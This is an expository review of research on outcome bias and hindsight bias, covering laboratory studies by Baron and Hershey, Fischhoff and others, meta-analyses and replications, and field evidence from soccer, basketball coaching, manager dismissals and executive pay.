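The differences are larger in Aiyer and colleagues' study than in the original, and one likely reason is that their participants saw only one ending. Many of the 1988 students said they remembered the grade they had given the first version of a case and repeated it for the second, which would shrink the bias whether or not they had thought about luck. But the two samples also differed in age and background, and the earlier figures are imprecise because they come from 20 students. This comparison therefore doesn't show that seeing both endings eliminates the bias. Most reviewers, like Aiyer and colleagues' participants, see only one ending.

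### Do people mean something else by a good decision?

The main objection to the experiments is that participants may have used "good decision" in the everyday sense of one that turned out well, as the diners who enjoyed their fish did. The participants' grades would then be sensible answers to a question the researchers did not intend to ask. Some evidence supports this objection.

Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account when evaluating the decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average was 4.44 among people who had read about a success and 4.20 among those who had read about a failure. Only 44 people chose 1 or 2, so most participants weren't breaking a rule they accepted if they let the outcome affect their evaluation.

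Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked in their 1988 study said that outcomes should not count in rating the quality of a decision. In Experiment 1, they asked the last eight students, and seven said this, while the eighth was unsure. In Experiment 4, 29 out of 33 said the same.

Nobody has established why the two groups disagreed. Before getting the question, the students had graded several pairs of cases that differed only in the ending, which may have made the role of luck obvious. Aiyer and colleagues' participants had read only one story. They may also have understood "the outcome" to include the outcomes that were possible beforehand, such as the 8% chance of death, which a good evaluation has to consider. When they explained their grades in their own words, only about one in six gave the outcome as a reason.

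People who said that outcomes should not count provide a better test, since they presumably understood the question as the researchers meant it, and they showed the bias too. In Experiment 1, it was statistically significant among the seven students who held this view. Four of the eight students said they had ignored outcomes, but all four had graded successes higher on average, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. Among the 44 such people in the replication, the average grade was 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The 0.75-point difference is about two-thirds of the difference in the full sample (d = 0.64), although with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

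Experiment 4 was a more systematic attempt at the same test. Baron and Hershey analyzed decision grades only from the 29 students who said that outcomes should not affect the grades. These students still graded decisions 2.90 points higher after a good result, on the scale from −30 to 30, a much smaller effect than in the gambles. Many of the students admitted afterwards that outcomes had influenced them, and most of those said they hadn't thought much about the role of outcomes until they saw the questions at the end.

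That admission does not fully rule out the objection. A student might have used "good decision" in the everyday sense while grading, then adopted a stricter standard when the question suggested one. That student would have failed to think about the standard rather than failed to apply it. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a reviewer who never considers whether results should count will give the same unfair grades.

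Baron and Hershey also avoided the problem by asking different questions. In Experiment 4, students predicted how competent each physician would be as a decision-maker in future, from 0 (the least competent in the United States) to 100 (the most competent). They were asked to imagine that patients would use these predictions to choose a physician. "Competent" doesn't ordinarily mean "lucky this time", and the physician had no part in carrying out the procedure. Even so, the 25 students who said that results should not affect their predictions gave predictions 3.41 points higher after good results. In 62% of comparisons the predictions were equal. Students who showed more bias in their predictions mostly showed more bias in their grades too (the correlation was 0.85).

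Experiment 5, which used the two decks of cards, departed further from the original wording. Its participants were students in Baron's course on thinking and decision-making, and each saw only one result. Before learning anything about the other student's choices, they said whether they would let that student choose for them again in each of eight situations, which ranged from the experimenter paying them $5 for agreeing to their paying $5 themselves. They answered again after learning what the student had chosen and whether the pair had won.

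Participants favored winners over losers when the other student began with the ordinary deck, as they had with the mystery deck. Of the 27 people who read about wins, 5 became more willing and none became less willing. Of the 26 who read about losses, 2 became more willing and 8 became less willing.

Experiment 5 can also help show whether people reward good luck or only punish bad luck, because these students had answered once before they knew the result. Across the four versions, 18 of the 56 people who read about wins became more willing to let the other student choose, and 20 of the 55 who read about losses became less willing. People seem to do both, about equally often, unlike in the two medical tests. The comparison isn't perfect, since participants learned which decks the student had picked at the same time as the results. And 67 of the 111 participants did not change their answers.

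The everyday meaning of "good decision" can't explain this, because participants were asked whether to hand over a choice. A participant might have believed that some people are reliably lucky with cards, but then that belief would be the mistake. Different meanings of "good decision" probably account for some of the large effect in Aiyer and colleagues' study, where most participants thought that outcomes should count, but they don't account for all of the bias.

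### When people expect results to matter

The stakes in Baron and Hershey's experiments were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by grading carelessly. A 2021 study by König-Kersting and colleagues, cited by Aiyer and colleagues, came closer to a practical decision. It found that the results of risky investments affected how much people trusted financial agents, even when those results were random.

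Lewis and Simmons, in *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020), used real prizes to study whether people also foresee the bias and choose accordingly. In their first study, 403 participants imagined a raffle for a $200 gift card in which they held either 60 or 30 of the 100 numbers and bought ten more for $10. Ten more numbers raise the expected winnings by $20, so the purchase is a good one in both cases. The winning number is then 50. The person who started with numbers 1 to 60 wins and the person who started with 1 to 30 loses, and the extra numbers change neither result.

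On a seven-point scale, participants rated the purchase 4.59 when they won and 3.18 when they lost. The effect was large (d of about 0.8), even though the decision had no influence on the result. This counts against the idea, suggested by the foot infection case, that people ignore results the decision did not cause. However, the two versions of the raffle also had different starting chances, so participants may have been reacting partly to those.

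From here, Lewis and Simmons reasoned that people who expect to feel better about spending money or effort when they win will be more willing to spend it when they are already likely to win. They wrote this as a simple formula:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × (increase in expected value) + w × (final expected value)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the expected result influences what a person pays. Someone without this bias has a w of 0 and pays only for the improvement. Suppose w is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to 20% adds $1 in expected value, and so does raising it from 80% to 90%. But the formula predicts that the person will pay $1.20 for the first increase and $2.60 for the second.

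In a laboratory test, 158 people decided whether to type "ab" a set number of times to improve their chances of winning various small prizes. Lewis and Simmons then ran one draw for real, and anyone who had agreed to type for that prize had to do it. For a $5 gift card, 110 repetitions would raise a person's chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. Across all prizes, the odds that someone would agree to type were about 3.5 times as high when their chance of winning was already high. Lewis and Simmons had confidently predicted the opposite until a pilot study changed their minds.

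People might simply dislike learning that their effort was wasted, which is more likely when the chances are poor. To check this, Lewis and Simmons repeated the experiment but promised to tell everyone whether their choice about typing had affected the result, so participants in both conditions were equally likely to learn that their effort had made no difference. The preference for improving good chances weakened, with odds about 2.1 times as high, but did not disappear.

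Another possibility is that people care more about a change from 91% to 97% than about a change from 3% to 9%, regardless of how they expect to feel later. If so, when they price tickets separately, their prices for 91% and 97% chances should also differ by more than their prices for 3% and 9% chances. Lewis and Simmons asked 140 people to price both the improvements and the separate tickets, again with real draws. Participants would pay about 45 cents more to improve a high chance than a low one. When they priced the tickets separately, the gap between the two high-chance tickets was about 6 cents larger than the gap between the two low-chance tickets, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

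The most direct evidence that outcome bias makes people prefer improving chances that are already good comes from imaginary scenarios. In one, a painful treatment lowers a patient's risk of dying from either 96% to 91% or 9% to 4%. In another, a new service raises a start-up's chance of getting an investment from either 5% to 12% or 88% to 95%. For each scenario, 373 people rated how likely they would be to act, then how they would feel about having acted if things went well and if they went badly. Those who expected a bigger difference in their feelings had a stronger preference for improving chances that were already good, and those who expected no difference had no such preference. This is a correlation, and some participants may have tried to be consistent because they answered both sets of questions one after the other.

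The treatment saves 5 patients in every 100 whether the risk of death starts at 96% or at 9%. A physician who expects blame whenever a patient dies has a reason to prefer the 9% group, since most patients in the 96% group will die whatever she does.

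## How much more foreseeable does an event seem once it has happened?

In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, students who had read how an event ended judged that ending to have been about 11 percentage points more likely beforehand, on average, than students who had not. Researchers have since found this effect, called hindsight bias, in many other settings. But the average effect is modest, and two large attempts to repeat one of the original experiments got opposite results.

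The description of the war between the British and the Gurkhas was about 150 words long and gave some reason to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and used to fighting in the mountains, where the British troops suffered from heat and cold. In one version of the experiment, Fischhoff randomly assigned 100 students in Jerusalem to five groups of 20. One group read no ending, and each of the others read a different one of the four possible endings. The British actually won, so three of the groups read a false ending. Every student estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes, and the estimates had to add up to 100%.

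| Ending | Judged without knowing the ending | Judged after reading that it happened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 points |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 points |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 points |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 points |

Three of the four groups thought that the ending they had read had been the likeliest one.

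Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. This gave him 24 comparisons like the four in the table, and in all of them the probability was higher after reading the ending. The differences averaged 10.8 points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4, with the largest for the British victory. Psychology students with at least a year of statistics showed much the same pattern as students with none. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

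Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The odds they gave a British victory rose from about 1:2 to about 4:3.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. In a group who read the story in Hebrew, the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among those told the British had won, 4.11 among those told the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those given no ending. The remark that the campaign "was not glorious" scored 5.89 among those told the Gurkhas had won and 4.50 among those given no ending. So although the students had all read the same description, they disagreed about which facts had been important as well as about the odds.

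### Trying to ignore the ending

Fischhoff next asked whether people can ignore an ending they know. In Experiment 2, 80 students in an introductory statistics class read all four events, each with one ending, and tried to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they could do this, their estimates should have matched those of students who hadn't known. Instead, they gave the ending a higher probability in 13 of 16 comparisons. The average difference was 9.2 points, which did not differ significantly from the original 10.8.

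The effect hardly appeared for the war this time. Students who tried to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% from students who had never read of it, and two of the other three endings were rated slightly less likely in hindsight than in foresight. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 people in each group. The foresight figures also came from the students in Experiment 1 and not from a new group assigned at random, which was a weakness in the design.

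In Experiment 3, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Some of the 94 knew an ending themselves, and the rest were the experiment's own foresight group. Those who knew an ending guessed higher in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 8.7 points. For the British victory, students who had read of it guessed 39.4% on average, and students who had read no ending guessed 26.4%.

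This experiment is the closest of the three to what a reviewer does, since a reviewer has to work out what somebody else could have expected. People who didn't know the ending could do the task, and their guesses differed from the answers of real foresight students by only 3.5 points on average.

A later experiment suggests that people can undo more of the bias than Fischhoff's students did. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual result an average probability of 59% under hindsight instructions and 49% when they answered again under foresight instructions, a drop about as large as the usual bias. But being asked the same question twice may suggest to people that their second answer should differ, and a reviewer usually answers only once.

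### Is it just learning?

Fischhoff accepted the objection that learning what happened can be a good reason to change an estimate. He imagined a judge who knows of four earlier wars exactly like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge can sensibly raise its probability from 50% to 60%, because the Gurkhas have now won three out of five. Fischhoff also admitted that nobody can say what the true probability of a British victory was in 1814, so the students who said 57% in Experiment 1 may have been no further from the truth than those who said 34%.

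The objection is much weaker against the other two experiments, which instead asked students what someone who did not know the ending would have thought. Learning more about the war should not change the answer to that. Similarly, someone who draws a red card from Baron and Hershey's mystery deck should raise their estimate of the chance that the next card is red, but can still say what the right estimate was before the draw. Fischhoff's students gave nearly the same figures whether they were judging with knowledge of the ending or trying to judge as if they did not know it.

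*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, defines hindsight bias as a failure to see how much one has learned and treats it as a form of overconfidence. People who underestimate what an event has taught them also underestimate how much they still have to learn. If a failure seems to have been predictable, they have little reason to change the methods that did not predict it.

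Roese and Vohs give the example of a physician who misses a tumor on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows the tumor clearly. Doctors should use the new image to treat the patient, but it is unreasonable to expect the first physician to have known what only the second image revealed.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs sum up the three components of hindsight bias as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen".

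The first is misremembering one's own forecast. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

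Believing that an event was inevitable is different from believing that someone knew or could have known it would happen, and a person can hold either belief without the other. Fischhoff (1974) points out in *Hindsight* that a person who thinks everything has a cause may believe that a prisoner's escape was bound to happen, yet deny that anyone was in a position to foresee it. Blank and Nestler (2006) reported that people looking back on Leipzig's candidacy for the Olympics saw the outcome as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

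Foreseeability matters most to a reviewer, because an engineer who could have foreseen that a pump would burst could perhaps have prevented it. Inevitability doesn't imply fault. A pump with a hidden crack may be bound to burst, but an engineer who couldn't have found the crack did nothing wrong by running the pump. The memory component matters only to reviewers who made their own forecast.

Researchers usually measure foreseeability by asking people about their own knowledge, but a reviewer makes a claim about someone else's. Experiment 3 suggests that people extend the bias to others. *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) describes further evidence from experiments with blurred pictures that gradually become clear. Participants who already knew what a picture showed thought that they or other people could recognize it much earlier than they really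 could. Someone who examines the first X-ray after seeing the second is in a similar position.

### Why the past looks predictable

One explanation is that people build a causal story around the result. Suppose a student reads that the Gurkhas won. She looks for a reason in the description and finds mountain fighting and the sufferings of the British troops. Facts that fit this reason now seem important, and she pays less attention to the small size of the Gurkha force. Once the story makes sense, she finds it hard to imagine the war ending differently and takes this as a sign that no other ending was likely. Fischhoff compares this backward reasoning to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

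The changes in the relevance ratings fit this account. As further evidence, Roese and Vohs cite findings that easily explained results produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones, and that a surprising result can increase the bias only if people find an explanation for it. They also describe the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people looking ahead can appreciate that many causes may combine to produce many different results, but when they look back, they concentrate on the one result that occurred and connect it to a few causes, which leaves little room for chance.

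The order of these steps is uncertain. Fischhoff considered the possibility that people first feel the result had to happen and then rearrange the facts to fit that feeling.

Anchoring is a simpler explanation. When people estimate a number, they often start from a prominent value and adjust it too little. Someone who knows that the British won may start from 100% and work down, stopping at 57% when a person without that knowledge would have said 34%. This would help explain why reading an ending raised the odds most when the ending had seemed unlikely. If people always stopped 15% of the way from the foresight probability to 100%, an ending with a foresight probability of 10% would rise to 23.5%, nearly tripling its odds, whereas one at 40% would rise to 49%, increasing its odds by less than half. However, adding ten points to every estimate would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern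 is weak evidence for anchoring.

Fischhoff preferred explanations in which people fit the result into what they already know. They do this so easily that they may not notice it has changed their view, which would explain why the students in Experiments 2 and 3 corrected so little for knowing the result. According to his 2025 review, even warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

One explanation, called knowledge updating, is that new information strengthens the memories that agree with it and leaves the others inactive, so people who try to recall their earlier view have to rebuild it from memories that have already changed. In a 1999 study by Linda Carli, which Roese and Vohs describe, participants read about a romantic encounter, and some of them learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details in ways that fitted the rape, while the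 others remembered the encounter as more like a typical romantic one. A reviewer could similarly remember warnings that were never in a case file.

If hindsight bias is a side effect of learning, it should appear even when people learn something only related to their earlier judgments. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found this in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2023), where they asked people to estimate the populations of countries. Participants showed the bias after learning the true populations of countries other than the ones they had judged, and their estimates for new countries also improved. The same process may therefore distort people's view of their past judgments and make their future ones more accurate.

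Blank, Musch and Pohl conclude that no single theory explains all of hindsight bias. They link distorted memories of forecasts mainly to basic memory processes, and distorted judgments of probability mainly to causal reasoning and to how easily thoughts come to mind. If they are right, a reviewer who never made a forecast should worry most that explaining what caused the outcome will distort their estimate of how likely it was.

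People may also want to believe they saw an event coming, because the belief is flattering and makes the world seem orderly. This motive probably adds to the bias in some cases, but the students had no personal stake in a war from 1814.

### How large is the bias?

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that the average effect of hindsight bias is between small and medium. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found an average correlation (r) of .17 between knowing a result and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average effect size (d) of .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42.

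These figures are on different scales and are closer than they look. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35. But the two teams described their results differently. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that the bias may be less worrying than researchers commonly assumed.

If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect size of d = .39 means that about 65% of people who know the result give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. In Fischhoff's first experiment, it was slightly over 70%.

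The average in the 2004 analysis may be too high. Guilbault and colleagues left out results for which they had no effect size, and only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished. Researchers often fail to publish or fully report weak results, so the missing effects may have been smaller.

Both teams also found larger effects for "almanac" questions, which ask about facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, than for other material. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and for results that were good or bad rather than neutral. Reviews of decisions usually concern case histories with bad results, so the average of .39 probably overstates the bias in that setting. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the effect also varied with familiarity with the task. They estimated that the bias might change nobody's decision, or at most the decisions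 of between 7% and 27% of people, depending on familiarity and the type of result.

Even the top of that range would leave most decisions unchanged, but a 7% chance of a different verdict might still worry someone whose career depends on a single review.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to rare accidents. The endings in Fischhoff's first experiment had average foresight probabilities between 6.3% and 44%. The least likely one, in a psychotherapy case, rose to 12.3% among students who had read that it happened. The gain was only 6 points, but it nearly doubled the apparent risk. These figures don't show whether a one-in-a-thousand failure would also seem about twice as likely afterwards, or whether the increase would be far larger.

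Recent attempts to repeat Experiment 2 have had conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) replicated it very closely with 890 people and found the bias, with an average d of 0.60. They also replicated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, using 608 people, and found an average d of 0.40.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the result. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they found an effect size of d = 0.12.

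Their abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 for this figure, which looks like a misprint. Such an interval should be roughly centered on the estimate, but its midpoint is 0.22. The mismatch would disappear if the estimate were 0.22, the upper limit were 0.17, or the lower limit were −0.13. Only the last correction gives an interval that includes zero, so readers can't tell from the abstract whether the pooled data showed a small but reliable bias or none. The abstract also prints "p < 0.05", the usual sign of a significant difference, beside the statement that there was no difference. In all three cases, the effect is well below the one in the 2021 replication.

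The samples are large enough that chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The participants' country, their language or the way they took part could all have made a difference, but nobody has tested these explanations. The open-science network FORRT lists another failed replication on its website, by Pinto in 2024, under the title *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Pinto's study also examined depressive symptoms, and its summary closely resembles that of the Brazilian study, so the two may not be independent.

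There are other reasons to doubt that the bias appears everywhere. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin describes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their research, recording their plans before seeing the results. If hindsight bias makes results seem more expected, and a written plan protects against this, those researchers should have found their results less expected than the others did. But the correlation between preregistering and finding the results expected was only −.01. Blank and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated how general the bias is. The test is fairly indirect, however, because the researchers chose whether to preregister and rated how expected their own results were.

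Fischhoff is more confident in his 2025 review, writing that fifty years of research have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. He concentrates on studies he especially likes, so the meta-analyses give a better estimate of the average size. Overall, the evidence supports a real but modest bias that varies considerably with the task. The 23-point shift for the British victory is a poor guide to the size of the bias in a typical review of a decision.

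### "They should have known"

Fischhoff's 1974 report describes how the bias can lead people to blame whoever made a decision. That spring, the Oregon State Penitentiary gave an overnight pass to Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer serving life. The state legislature had created such passes to help prisoners stay in touch with the outside world, and Bowles had been a model prisoner. He ran away, and later kidnapped and probably murdered a couple. A local newspaper called the pass an error in screening, because his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted.

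Bowles's good behavior in prison was a reason to think he would come back, but after the escape it could look like part of a plan to get out. Read this way, his record makes the escape seem likely from the start, and it is easy to assume that the warden, Cupp, saw the same signs and ignored them. Cupp then appears irresponsible or incompetent. Kneer and Skoczeń found this chain among readers of their flood story, from a higher estimated probability to a judgment of negligence and then to blame.

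To say that someone should have known is to claim both that the information available at the time pointed to danger and that a competent person would have noticed. Hindsight bias makes the first claim seem obvious, and the second then seems to need little proof. The newspaper was looking at the one prisoner who had not returned from a pass, but a fair reviewer would also want to know how many prisoners with similar records had received passes and returned.

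Some people should have known, and Fischhoff allowed that Cupp might have been one of them. He allowed the same of Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander at Pearl Harbor, who lost his command after the Japanese attack in 1941. American intelligence had broken Japanese codes, and a congressional committee later produced 39 volumes of evidence, much of it highly critical of those responsible for the base's security. But the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that before the attack, the signals pointing to it were ambiguous and hard to separate from irrelevant ones, and that they became clear only afterwards.

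If Kimmel saw the attack on Pearl Harbor coming, or could have, and failed to act, he was negligent, and the navy needed a better officer. If the signs were clear only in retrospect, critics could at most accuse him of failing to prepare for every possible surprise, which he may not have had the resources to do. Replacing him would then have done little to prevent another disaster, because his successor would have faced the same uncertainty.

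## Is good luck rewarded when money and careers are at stake?

Coaches, clubs and employers reward good luck and punish bad luck, even when money and careers are at stake. The clearest evidence comes from professional sport, where researchers can separate luck from skill unusually well. Company boards have also paid chief executives for good luck, but outcome bias may not have been the reason.

Outcome bias is harder to identify in field data than in experiments. Baron and Hershey could describe the same decision with two different outcomes, but in real life, people who get better results have usually done something better. A sales manager who promotes whoever sold most may be making a sound inference about skill, and the sales figures alone can't show whether she gives them too much weight.

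Researchers therefore look for cases where results differ but performance does not. They can compare narrow winners with narrow losers, such as teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one. They can also check whether rewards depend on something that affected the result but that the people being judged could not control, such as the price of oil.

### Shots that hit the post

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied soccer shots that hit the frame of the goal. A difference of centimeters determines whether a ball that hits the post bounces into the net or back onto the field. An article in The Conversation about the research reports more than 13,000 such shots. The ball went in 2,387 times (about 18%) and stayed out 10,679 times.

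Gauriot and Page matched each scoring shot with non-scoring shots taken within 45 cm of the same place. As far as the data could show, the scorers and non-scorers had performed equally well on average. Even so, sports journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match.

The ratings are open to the same objection as the word "decision" in the laboratory, because a journalist who rates a player's match may mean to include how much his goal helped the team. Playing time is harder to explain in this way, because a coach picking a team wants players who will do well in the next match. A lucky goal might make a player more confident, but Gauriot and Page found that neither his later performance nor his expected performance in the next match accounted for the extra minutes.

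The main remaining weakness of the comparison is that the matched shots were not quite identical. A ball that goes in off the post probably struck it slightly nearer the inside, so the shot was slightly more accurate. But that is very weak evidence of skill compared with everything else a coach sees in a match, and it seems unlikely to justify a noticeable change in playing time.

Gauriot and Page describe their finding as a violation of Holmström's informativeness principle. A coach who has seen the shot hit the post learns nothing more about the player from the bounce, so the bounce should not affect the player's reward.

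The effect was larger when the goal was critical to the outcome of the match, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked. It was also larger for up-and-coming players than for established ones. A lucky bounce is not evidence of a player's ability, although a coach who knows little about a young player should learn more from each new piece of real evidence. If extra playing time helps a young player to improve or to be noticed, one bounce could have lasting effects.

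A less formal analysis points the same way. American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* compared players who had scored or missed a big chance. The scorers averaged 67 minutes in the next game, and those who had missed averaged 61. This comparison doesn't isolate luck as well, because scoring from a big chance depends more on skill than a bounce off the post does.

The Conversation article also describes a study of young researchers in the Netherlands who had applied for a postdoctoral grant. Those who narrowly qualified later won much more funding and were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed out, although they did not publish more in the years after the award. Later committees may have treated the first grant as a sign of talent. But a grant also provides money and time, so unlike the goal off the post, it could have changed what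 its winners could do.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

A basketball coach can change his starting line-up after every game. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, asked whether coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) do so for good reasons. A heavy defeat is evidence that something is wrong, but a one-point defeat is nearly the same evidence as a one-point win. A coach who learns sensibly from results should therefore be about equally likely to change his line-up after either one-point result.

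Brigham Young University's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports that coaches changed their line-ups after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price writes that the data covered more than 20,000 games, and that coaches were 17 percent more likely to make a change after a close loss than after a close win. These figures don't match, since a third is about 33 percent more than a quarter, possibly because the university's figures cover a range of small margins, while Price describes the jump exactly at the line between winning and losing.

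The comparison would be misleading if teams that win close games were better than teams that lose them. But Price reports that teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Lefgren and his colleagues also found that coaches made more changes after a loss, even when the loss was expected.

They ran a separate test using free throws, which players take unopposed after certain fouls. A team can do little to affect how many its opponents make. Teams take about 25 free throws a game and make 75% of them, and with so few shots, chance alone will often move that figure up or down by nearly 9 percentage points. In February 2010, the Detroit Pistons made only 10 of 22 free throws while the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. Detroit lost by six points, but would have done about ten points better if both teams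 had shot free throws at the average rate.

When an opponent made 80% of its free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game. We would expect a small effect, because the difference is worth only 2.5 points over 25 shots, which seldom turns a win into a loss. If it did so in 7% of games, and each loss raised the chance of a change by 8 percentage points, the effect would be just over half a percentage point.

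Coaches might influence their opponents' shooting by telling players to foul the worst shooters. If some coaches were good at this, their opponents would shoot badly game after game, but Price reports that this doesn't happen. Betting markets couldn't predict free-throw luck. Relative free-throw success was strongly correlated with the final score but almost uncorrelated with the point spread, the margin of victory that bookmakers set before the game.

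Brigham Young University reports that, in the researchers' model, hasty changes in response to luck led to about one extra loss per team per season. The coaches also made the opposite mistake of changing too little after narrow wins, especially in games they should have won easily, and none in the sample was immune to the bias.

The coaches' reasoning is less certain. A coach may know that a one-point loss was bad luck but change the line-up anyway, because the owner and the fans expect him to do something. He would still be responding to luck, but the outcome bias would be the owner's and the fans'.

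Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the pattern again in the NBA, and also in the top women's league, college basketball and the National Football League. They also report that it has weakened over time in some instances, so professionals may be able to unlearn it.

These coaches were reviewing their own choices, whereas most reviewers judge other people. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, applied the same comparison to coaches' assessments of professional football players. After narrow losses, coaches rated their players much lower than after narrow wins, and player turnover tripled. The bias was greater when objective measures of performance were less complete and coaches had to rely more on their own judgment. This finding is difficult for reviewers because a result can also be real evidence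 when the record is incomplete. Ferguson's coaches seem to have treated the result as evidence even when the margin was too small to provide much.

### Firing the manager

European soccer clubs often dismiss their managers (head coaches) mid-season. In *For What It's Worth*, van Ours (2025) studied 264 of these replacements in the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2017 and 2025. He examined whether clubs react to how well their teams have played or only to the results.

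To measure how well a team had played, he used expected goals, a statistic that gives each shot a probability of becoming a goal. The probability depends on such things as the distance and angle of the shot and the type of pass before it. He then converted expected goals into expected points. If a team has x expected goals, the probability that it scores exactly k goals is roughly

P(k) = xᵏ × e⁻ˣ ÷ k!

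Suppose a team creates chances worth two goals and allows its opponents chances worth one. This formula gives it about a 61% chance of winning and a 21% chance of drawing. A win earns three points and a draw earns one, so a performance like this would earn about two points on average, but the team gets none if it loses.

Van Ours's statistical model included a club's expected and actual points from the previous three matches. It also included accumulated disappointment, the gap between the points the club had won that season and the points predicted from bookmakers' odds. If clubs judged managers by the quality of play alone, actual points should have made no difference once these other measures were included. In all five leagues, a club with fewer actual points from those matches was more likely to replace its manager. Recent expected points had a statistically significant effect only in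 Germany.

That second result is weaker than it looks because bookmakers also take account of how well a team has been playing. As van Ours acknowledges, the disappointment measure may therefore already contain some of that information. The first result is also open to question, because expected goals assume that an average player takes each shot and so miss part of what makes a team good or bad. Actual results may contain some information about the manager that expected points leave out, and a club would be right to use it.

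In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) used injuries to opposing players to measure luck, so they did not have to rely on a measure of performance. A manager has almost no control over which opponents are fit, yet the researchers found that these injuries had a significant effect on dismissals.

Dismissing a manager after bad luck can look like good judgment, because an unlucky team will usually do better once its luck returns to normal. Van Ours found that when a team had won no more points than its recent play merited, it gained between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match after replacing its manager. He had no comparison group of equally unlucky clubs that kept their managers, but he cites a 2021 study by Flepp and Franck that made this comparison. They found that results recovered after a run of bad luck whether or not the club had replaced its manager.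 A club that judges the dismissal by later results will probably conclude that it worked and do the same thing next time.

Van Ours suggests that clubs may have reason to act like this, because their stakeholders disagree about whether expected goals are a good measure of performance. A club that keeps an unlucky manager may have to defend him to supporters who judge him only by the defeats.

### Paying executives for luck

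When the price of crude oil rises, oil companies make more money, but their chief executives deserve no credit for the increase. Under the simple theory of pay, shareholders should filter the effect of such price changes out of executives' pay, just as Holmström's farm workers should not bear the loss when a natural disaster destroys a crop. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether shareholders do this.

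Bertrand and Mullainathan first estimated how much of a company's performance came from observable events outside the chief executive's control, and then measured how pay responded to that part. Suppose profits rise by $10 million, and $6 million of that comes from a higher oil price. Under the simple theory, the board should base the executive's raise on the other $4 million. They found that pay responded as much to a dollar gained by luck as to any other dollar, as if the board had counted the full $10 million.

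This shows that companies paid for luck, but it doesn't show that directors mistook luck for skill. Bertrand and Mullainathan favored a different explanation, which they call skimming, in which an executive who has gained control over how the board sets pay can use a good year as cover for a raise. To test this, they compared companies by how well shareholders could keep executives in check, and found that better-governed companies paid less for luck. The directors of a badly governed company may understand that the oil price produced the profits and approve the raise anyway. That would be a failure of oversight, not necessarily a case of outcome bias.

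In other explanations, paying for luck benefits shareholders. When an industry booms, its executives may get better offers elsewhere, so companies have to pay more to keep them. A company may also want its chief executive to respond to luck, for example by drilling more when oil becomes expensive, and pay that rises with the oil price could encourage this.

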